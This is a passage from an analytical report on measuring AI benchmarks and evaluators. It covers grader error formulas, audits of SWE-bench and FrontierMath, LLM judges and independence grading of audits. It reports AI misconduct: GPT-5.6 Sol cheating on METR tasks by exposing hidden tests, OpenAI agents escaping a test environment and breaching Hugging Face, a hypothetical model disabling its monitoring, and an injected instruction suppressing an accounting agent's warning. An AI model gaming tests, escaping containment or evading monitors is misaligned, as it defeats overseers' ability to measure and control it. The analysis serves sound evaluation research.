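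The organiser's choices affect the score before grading begins. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch analysis in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on a science test, depending on the settings. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task, moved another model's score on a version of SWE-bench by up to 15 percentage points. Network faults also affect scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch tested the model Grok 4 on Epoch's hardest set in July 2025. An interrupted answer generally counted as wrong, and Grok 4 scored 2%.

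For a grader, a miss is a wrong output that it passes, and a false alarm is a right one that it fails. If θ is the share of tasks the model really solves, and *m* and *f* are again the miss and false-alarm rates, then

measured score = θ(1 − *f*) + (1 − θ)*m*.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. It would produce these scores:

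| True success rate | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

A model that can solve nothing scores 30%, and a nearly perfect one scores eight points too low. At a true score of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out. The grader also makes models look more alike because it multiplies every true difference by 1 − *m* − *f*, here 0.6, so the 55-point gap between the second model and the last becomes 33 points.

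Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the formula:

θ = (measured score − *m*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

A measured score of 66% then becomes a true rate of 60%. But the organiser has to estimate *m* and *f* from answers that people have also marked, and those estimates are uncertain. If people have marked 100 answers as right and 100 as wrong, the method of Lee and colleagues would put the true rate at 60%, plus or minus about eight points, however many tasks the benchmark contains. Many of the improvements developers announce are smaller than this margin.

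### Audits of three benchmarks

Faulty graders are easy to overlook while models are weak. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have graders that reject every correct solution. A model that can solve a fifth of the other 90 fails 82 tasks in total, so the 10 broken ones are hard to notice. A model that can solve 95% of the other 90 fails about 15, and 10 of those are broken. This may partly explain why the largest audits came after models had begun to do well.

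OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, audited two versions of SWE-bench, and Epoch audited FrontierMath.

| Benchmark | Time in use before the results | Problems reviewed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | 138 of 500, which a model often failed | At least 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | At least 8 months | 286 of 731, which an automatic filter flagged | About 30% of the 731 broken |
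| FrontierMath | 19 months | The full set of 350 | Errors addressed in 42% |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to a problem, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

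In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details that the task did not specify. One test checks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems the engineers reviewed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Selecting problems that a model fails is a good way to find false alarms (correct fixes rejected) but a poor way to find misses (bad fixes accepted), because a test that accepts a bad fix records a pass. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how often SWE-bench Verified gives credit for wrong answers.

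If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model could score higher by remembering the original fixes, which are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its written reasoning which later release of the software had introduced the option that the hidden tests required. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

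OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, less than five months later. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews differed most over tests that miss incomplete fixes and so push scores up. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

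Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not account for broken tasks that it missed. OpenAI also does not describe mixing in tasks it believed to be sound, which would have shown how often the engineers wrongly judge a task to be broken. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the entire set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That figure leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient, so it should be lower than OpenAI's. The audit supports the view that broken tasks are common, though the two audits leave a wide range for the true share. The auditor reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's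 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI names no outside reviewer for either of its audits. It has an interest in the result, because its models look better if their failures can be blamed on a broken test. But it was also criticising a benchmark it had curated, a recommendation it had made and models it had trained, which makes a self-serving result less likely. An outside team could settle much of the doubt by reviewing a random sample of tasks, including ones that models usually pass.

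When Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, which was far too low. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced a record score that December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumes 10% in its forecast to be cautious. Models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch guessed that unlimited further attempts would raise this to at most 70%. Subtracting 10% for errors from the remaining 30% left 20% of the problems sound but probably out of reach.

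In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Together these are four times the share of faulty problems that Epoch had cautiously assumed in its forecast eight months earlier, so the forecast had probably counted many faulty problems as hard ones.

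Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction but the models' order stayed similar. A wrong answer key usually has this effect because it penalises every model that finds the right answer. Rankings can therefore stay much the same even when grader errors make the scores misleading. They are less reliable when models are close or a set is small. In January 2026, Epoch had found that its grader was rejecting correct answers to one of the 48 problems in its hardest set. Five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it, and each gained about two points.

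Epoch AI audited its own benchmark and names no outside body that checked the corrections. It has since tried a grader that leaves less room for mistakes. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 open problems for which models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but it may prove the wrong thing if the problem's translation into Lean is wrong. An existing project had translated 50 of the problems. Epoch had AI translate the other 18 and warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

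### AI models as judges

No software test or answer key can mark a summary of a contract or advice to a patient. People can, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. It either marks each answer separately or picks the better of two. To check the judge, people mark a sample of the same answers, and the organiser counts how often its verdicts match theirs.

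Like overall accuracy, plain agreement with people can make a judge that approves everything look good. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) prefers Youden's *J*, which equals 1 − *m* − *f*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves everything or guesses. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by *J*. Fiedler cites earlier work in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%, and criticizes developers for commonly reporting raw verdicts without correction or a margin of error.

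The correction formula assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model's answers. Lee and colleagues prove that, if this is true, an organiser can measure a judge's error rates on one set of answers and apply them to another, even if the second set contains many more wrong ones. This would save much human marking. Fiedler tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, by having two judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

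| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The assumption looks tolerable in maths, where the differences are within the margin of error, but it fails badly in biology. Mistral Large was not detectably better than guessing when it graded Gemma 3's biology answers. Validating it on Qwen's answers would not have revealed this problem.

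A judge like this can reverse a comparison, and correcting its scores can widen the error. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%. The judge passes 10% of wrong answers from either model, but it fails 25% of A's right answers and only 10% of B's. A then scores 49% and B scores 54%. If the organiser measures the judge's error rates on B's answers and uses them to correct both scores, A stays at about 49% and B rises to 55%. The worse model now leads by six points, and the organiser believes the bias is gone. Fiedler found such a reversal in his data, with a margin of error that excluded the true result. Marking a sample of each model's answers avoids the problem but uses up much of the saving from using the judge.

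Judges can also change their verdicts from one run to the next. When Stanford AIMS Lab simulated repeated test runs, disagreement between raters, human or AI, was the largest source of unstable scores that an organiser could address. Averaging several verdicts reduces this random variation, but not a consistent bias or a shared mistake.

### People as the answer key

All of these methods treat the human verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so openly, assuming that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when people make mistakes, the judge's measured error rates show how often it disagrees with the human marker, rather than how often it is wrong.

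The distortion can be large even if the human markers are quite good. Suppose a marker misjudges 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones in a set of 1,000, of which 900 are right. She correctly marks 90 of the 100 wrong answers as wrong, but also marks 90 right answers as wrong. A perfect judge would pass those 90 right answers, which are half of the 180 she marked as wrong, so checking it against her verdicts would give it a miss rate of 50%. A judge that copied all her mistakes would appear to have a miss rate of zero.

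*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a formula for recovering the judge's error rates when the organiser knows the marker's. The formula requires the judge and the marker to make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when a fluent, confident wrong answer can fool both. Someone must also have measured the marker's error rates, so the marker needs checking too.

Some disagreements come from differences in taste rather than mistakes. Two competent editors may prefer different summaries because one values brevity and the other completeness. If they agree on 80% of pairs, a judge that agrees with one of them on 80% of pairs is doing as well as the other editor. If it agrees with that editor on 95%, it might only have learned that editor's taste.

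The same person's standards can also change during grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a small study of people building software on language models, Shankar and colleagues described participants who needed criteria to grade outputs but revised those criteria as they graded, for instance when they saw a kind of failure they had not thought of. The researchers called this criteria drift. If a marker changes her criteria after 60 of 100 answers, the first 60 verdicts follow a different rule from the last 40, and a judge applying one rule cannot match both. Regrading the early answers would help, though it may prompt further revisions.

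### When the model cheats

A grader may establish exactly what a model did without settling whether it counts as success. This happened in June 2026, when the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

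METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts:

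| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A handful of long tasks can have this much effect because there are few tasks long enough to show where the model's success rate falls below half. Suppose ten tasks each take a person a full day, and the model solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three of five) if METR drops the tasks where the model cheated. Day-long tasks are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

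Each rule suits a somewhat different purpose. Someone who wants to use the model for programming has good reason to count cheating as failure, since code that only tricks the tests is useless. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried may find 11.3 hours too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. In this case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

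Counting cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend as a measure of programming skill, though finding a hole in a test environment is itself a worrying skill. The resulting figure is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Every rule except the most permissive depends on METR noticing the cheating. Any cheating it misses counts as an honest success, which raises the estimate just as a grader's misses do. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so another organisation could get a different result with the same tasks and rule.

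The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors.

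## How organisations that evaluate AI are assessed

METR warned that none of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust, and readers had to trust METR on both the figures and the warning. No accreditation assessor watches METR run its tests, and no regulator inspects its files the way the PCAOB inspects an auditor's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for both kinds of overseer for the organisations that check "frontier" AI developers, those with the most capable systems. For now, outsiders have to judge an evaluation organisation largely by who funds it, what the developer lets it see and what it is free to publish.

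### Who evaluates, and who pays

METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which it defines as AI models secretly undermining their developers to pursue unintended goals. Goodfire makes tools for examining what happens inside a model. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI, have tested models before release. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, a commercial AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models.

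METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but a developer it displeases may stop inviting it to do evaluations, just as a client may stop paying an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that developers take part voluntarily. Governments could pay for the work instead, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most of them can hire and keep enough specialists to do it alone.

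At the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access to a model than its ordinary users did. A few had early or deeper access under contracts whose terms were rarely public. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only the final version start too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures rather than on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but its points about harm before release and company procedures are hard to dispute.

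### A test that escaped

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own for long periods. Evaluators have to contain an agent as well as score it correctly, so the breach is evidence about how safely developers run evaluations.

In a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did and notifying the organisations they affected.

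California law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A company therefore may not have to report an accident during a test, even if it harms a third party.

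OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate the breach. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine seven questions that both sides agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach.

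The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they admitted in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Readers can therefore discount the findings, but without an error rate they cannot tell by how much. The report still revealed the scale of the attack.

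### The September pledges

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. The industry uses the name "embedded evaluators" for people who work inside a developer on these terms.

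OpenAI published the four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but there is less reason to delay a finding that the company ignored its own rules.

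Publication became the main difficulty. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic then announced. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a stricter arrangement that OpenAI had already tried over the summer. OpenAI announced four new pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

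| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams. No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve it |
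| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, under escort and on OpenAI's devices. Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad public summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six staff for four months. Selected models, data and monitoring systems, and employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

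The other November pilots cover different work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this would cover less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training. ITPro reports that those researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's work, which makes Goodfire partly a supplier to the company it is assessing.

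Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is essential. One limit is that Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and no log showed it, Apollo could not report the claim unless OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

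Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, denied that the assessments were independent.

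The critics are right about the pledge, because few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. Whether the access is enough depends on the claim being assessed. Transluce may be able to judge a set of tests without reading anybody's messages, but an assessor checking whether managers overrode a safety rule would probably need to read them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. In early October, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before on pretexts. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

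Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed it for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three warned that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to speak.

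OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It says the three safety researchers it fired violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "significant breach of trust". In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said an internal investigation had confirmed the mishandling. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

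It is unclear from these statements why OpenAI dismissed them. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, but it can also enforce its confidentiality rules selectively. Employees who cannot tell which happened may become more cautious with evaluators. That would lower an embedded evaluator's detection rate even if its contract and skill stayed the same.

### Four levels of assurance

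Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier developer state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how much the auditor saw and how much it had to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests of several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
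| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Extensive documents, samples of training logs and interviews across the company | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
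| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the two highest levels as infeasible for now. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

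The paper describes METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the earliest AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, answered written questions and made key employees available for interviews. Reviews like this can change what a developer tells the public. After a later review, on the risks of AI that automates AI research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its published report along the lines METR's updated review had anticipated.

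The higher levels cover more of the company because an auditor can be right about one system but wrong about the developer. A company might have a well-guarded public chatbot and a poorly guarded internal tool with wider permissions. It might also change the software around a model after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. They want auditors' conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

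The levels mainly specify procedure and access, with stricter independence rules at higher levels, but they do not specify a detection rate. One AAL-1 auditor might catch 80% of dangerous abilities and another 20%, and both could truthfully report that they found nothing in three weeks. The lists of what auditors can catch at each level come from reasoning about access, not from trials in which auditors looked for faults that someone else already knew about. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if developers took its advice.

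### How much access is enough

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. They propose a common vocabulary for the kinds and levels of access. This makes contracts comparable, but the benefit of each extra level of access still has to be measured.

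Goyal and colleagues ran an experiment using audit questions to which they knew the right answers. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied how much access it had to the model's internals, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented computing power. Because they knew the answers, they could score the probe at each combination of these three resources.

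The least access was the model's output alone. With more, the probe saw the numerical scores behind the output, and then the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting from the last. The results differed by task:

| Audit question | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
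| Did the developer swap in the answer to a different query? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early hidden layers |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four large language models | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from the other resources |

When the probe was tested on kinds of lie it had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did. An evaluator checking for discrimination might therefore do better to negotiate for more queries than for access to the model's internals, but one who suspects the developer of faking its answers should insist on internal access.

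The results depend on the probes as well as the resources, so a better method might achieve more with the same access. Most of the audited models were tiny. The experiment also left out documents and interviews, which are a large part of what embedded evaluators want. But it scored its auditor against known answers, which the AAL framework does not do.

### Grading independence

Professional codes treat auditors as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, consider this too crude for audits of AI agents, especially when the auditor uses AI agents too. They grade independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

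| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what technology it shares with the audited system | Evidence: who could have altered the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
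| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, but only before it commits a record to a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared trained component, and fixed-rule checks that the auditor can run alone | Only someone who can compromise the secure hardware that produced the records |

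The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades: for who appoints the auditor, which model the auditor uses, and where the evidence comes from. An auditor appointed by a regulator (3) who uses the audited company's model (0) to assess the agent's own account of itself (0) gets a 0. The argument for this rule is that someone trying to cheat an audit needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve the system whatever the evidence shows, an auditor with the same blind spots as the audited system misses the same problems, and false records can support a false conclusion.

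The substrate axis rests on a simple model of shared errors. Suppose some faults defeat every reviewer who uses a certain component, with probability γ, and each reviewer independently misses any other fault with probability *q*. Then *k* such reviewers all miss a fault with probability

γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ.

If each reviewer alone misses 10% of faults and γ, the share that every reviewer misses, is 4.6%, two reviewers together miss 4.9%. Two fully independent reviewers would miss 1%. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the share missed below γ. The 4.6% figure is the highest value of γ consistent with a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would. The judges in that study were marking text rather than auditing agents.

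Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault that the audited agent had missed. One fault is an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that makes an accounting agent suppress a warning. The other is a log that an operator altered afterwards.

| Audit | Grades (principal, substrate, evidence) | Overall | Hidden instruction | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
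| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, different technology | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60% |
| Outside firm, different technology | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90% |
| Regulator's appointee, different technology | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% | 100% |

These results follow from the model's assumptions and have not been measured. One assumption, which nobody has checked, is that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The model does show how an internal team could do better than an outside firm at finding the hidden instruction if the outside firm relied on the same AI model.

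Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade is suited to cases where an opponent picks the weakest point, but less suited to honest mistakes. In the paper's model, an internal team with tamper-proof records would report about 31% of hidden instructions if it used another vendor's AI, and 52% if it met the requirements for substrate grade 3, but its overall grade would be 1 in both cases. Publishing all three grades, as the protocol requires, preserves information that the overall grade leaves out.

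METR's arrangement at Anthropic is hard to place on the principal axis. Anthropic chose METR, which ranks it below an auditor appointed by a third party, but METR takes no fee. If METR's conclusions rest on ordinary company logs, its evidence grade is 1, and its overall grade cannot be higher than 1, however independent its staff are.

Under the protocol, auditors should also state what each record covers, because an authentic record can be incomplete. One provider of verification tools found 74 web addresses where its software had stopped reading when it reached its size limit. A valid digital signature on such a record would prove only that nobody had altered the part the software had read.

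ISO/IEC 42006 requires bodies that certify AI management systems to be impartial. Ghanem and Al-Bander place the standard on the principal axis and find nothing in it about shared technology or tamper-proof evidence. A certifier could therefore meet the standard's impartiality rules while reading a client's documents with the same AI model the client uses.

### Independent misses and dependent finds

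An independent evaluator can easily miss a fault. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in one session in 10,000. A publicly funded institute with no obligations to the developer has three weeks and runs 2,000 sessions. Even if it would recognise the behaviour at once, it has an 82% chance of never seeing it. A team employed by the developer reads 50,000 sessions from internal use and has a more than 99% chance of seeing it. If the developer suppressed half of that team's findings, the public would still have about a 50% chance of hearing about the fault from the team, compared with 18% from the institute.

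In the summer pilot at OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood reported faults even though they worked under the developer's control. OpenAI escorted them, owned their computers and could redact their public summary. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and gave the company a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The evaluators depended on OpenAI for access and publication rather than for money, so the pilot is weak evidence of what a paid evaluator would have done. Their detection rate can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities they missed.

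In DeAngelo's terms, independence mostly protects the second factor, the probability that a verifier reports what it has found. Independence matters most when the report is clean. Suppose half of all systems have a serious fault, and an evaluator finds 80% of those faults and raises no false alarms. If it publishes everything, a clean report lowers the risk of a fault from 50% to 17%. If the developer can turn half of the bad reports into clean ones, a clean report lowers the risk only to 38%, even though the evaluator is just as good at finding faults.

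A right to disclose redactions recovers some of that value, because readers can tell whether a report was censored. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That statement is useful only if readers trust METR, and METR's independence is a good reason to do so.

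Independence offers much less assurance about the first factor, finding the fault, and few proposals for judging evaluators test it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of its method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, along with interviews with six experts. The trials found problems but could not show what share of the problems they had found. Many proposals have not been tried at all. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing AI systems as a whole rather than just their models, and found that 65.5% proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one.

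## Testing verifiers with back-checks and planted faults

To measure what share of faults a verifier catches, a tester needs known answers. She can get them through a back-check, in which someone repeats the verifier's measurement and compares the results, or by planting a fault in a case and checking whether the verifier reports it.

Back-checks use real cases, so they resemble the verifier's normal work, but the known answer is only as accurate as the second measurement. A tester who plants a fault knows the correct answer, but the case is artificial. Planting faults also requires fewer cases when faults are rare. If 5% of claims are faulty, a tester has to repeat about 600 checks to get 30 faulty cases, whereas she needs only 30 cases if she plants the faults.

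### Pollution audits in Gujarat

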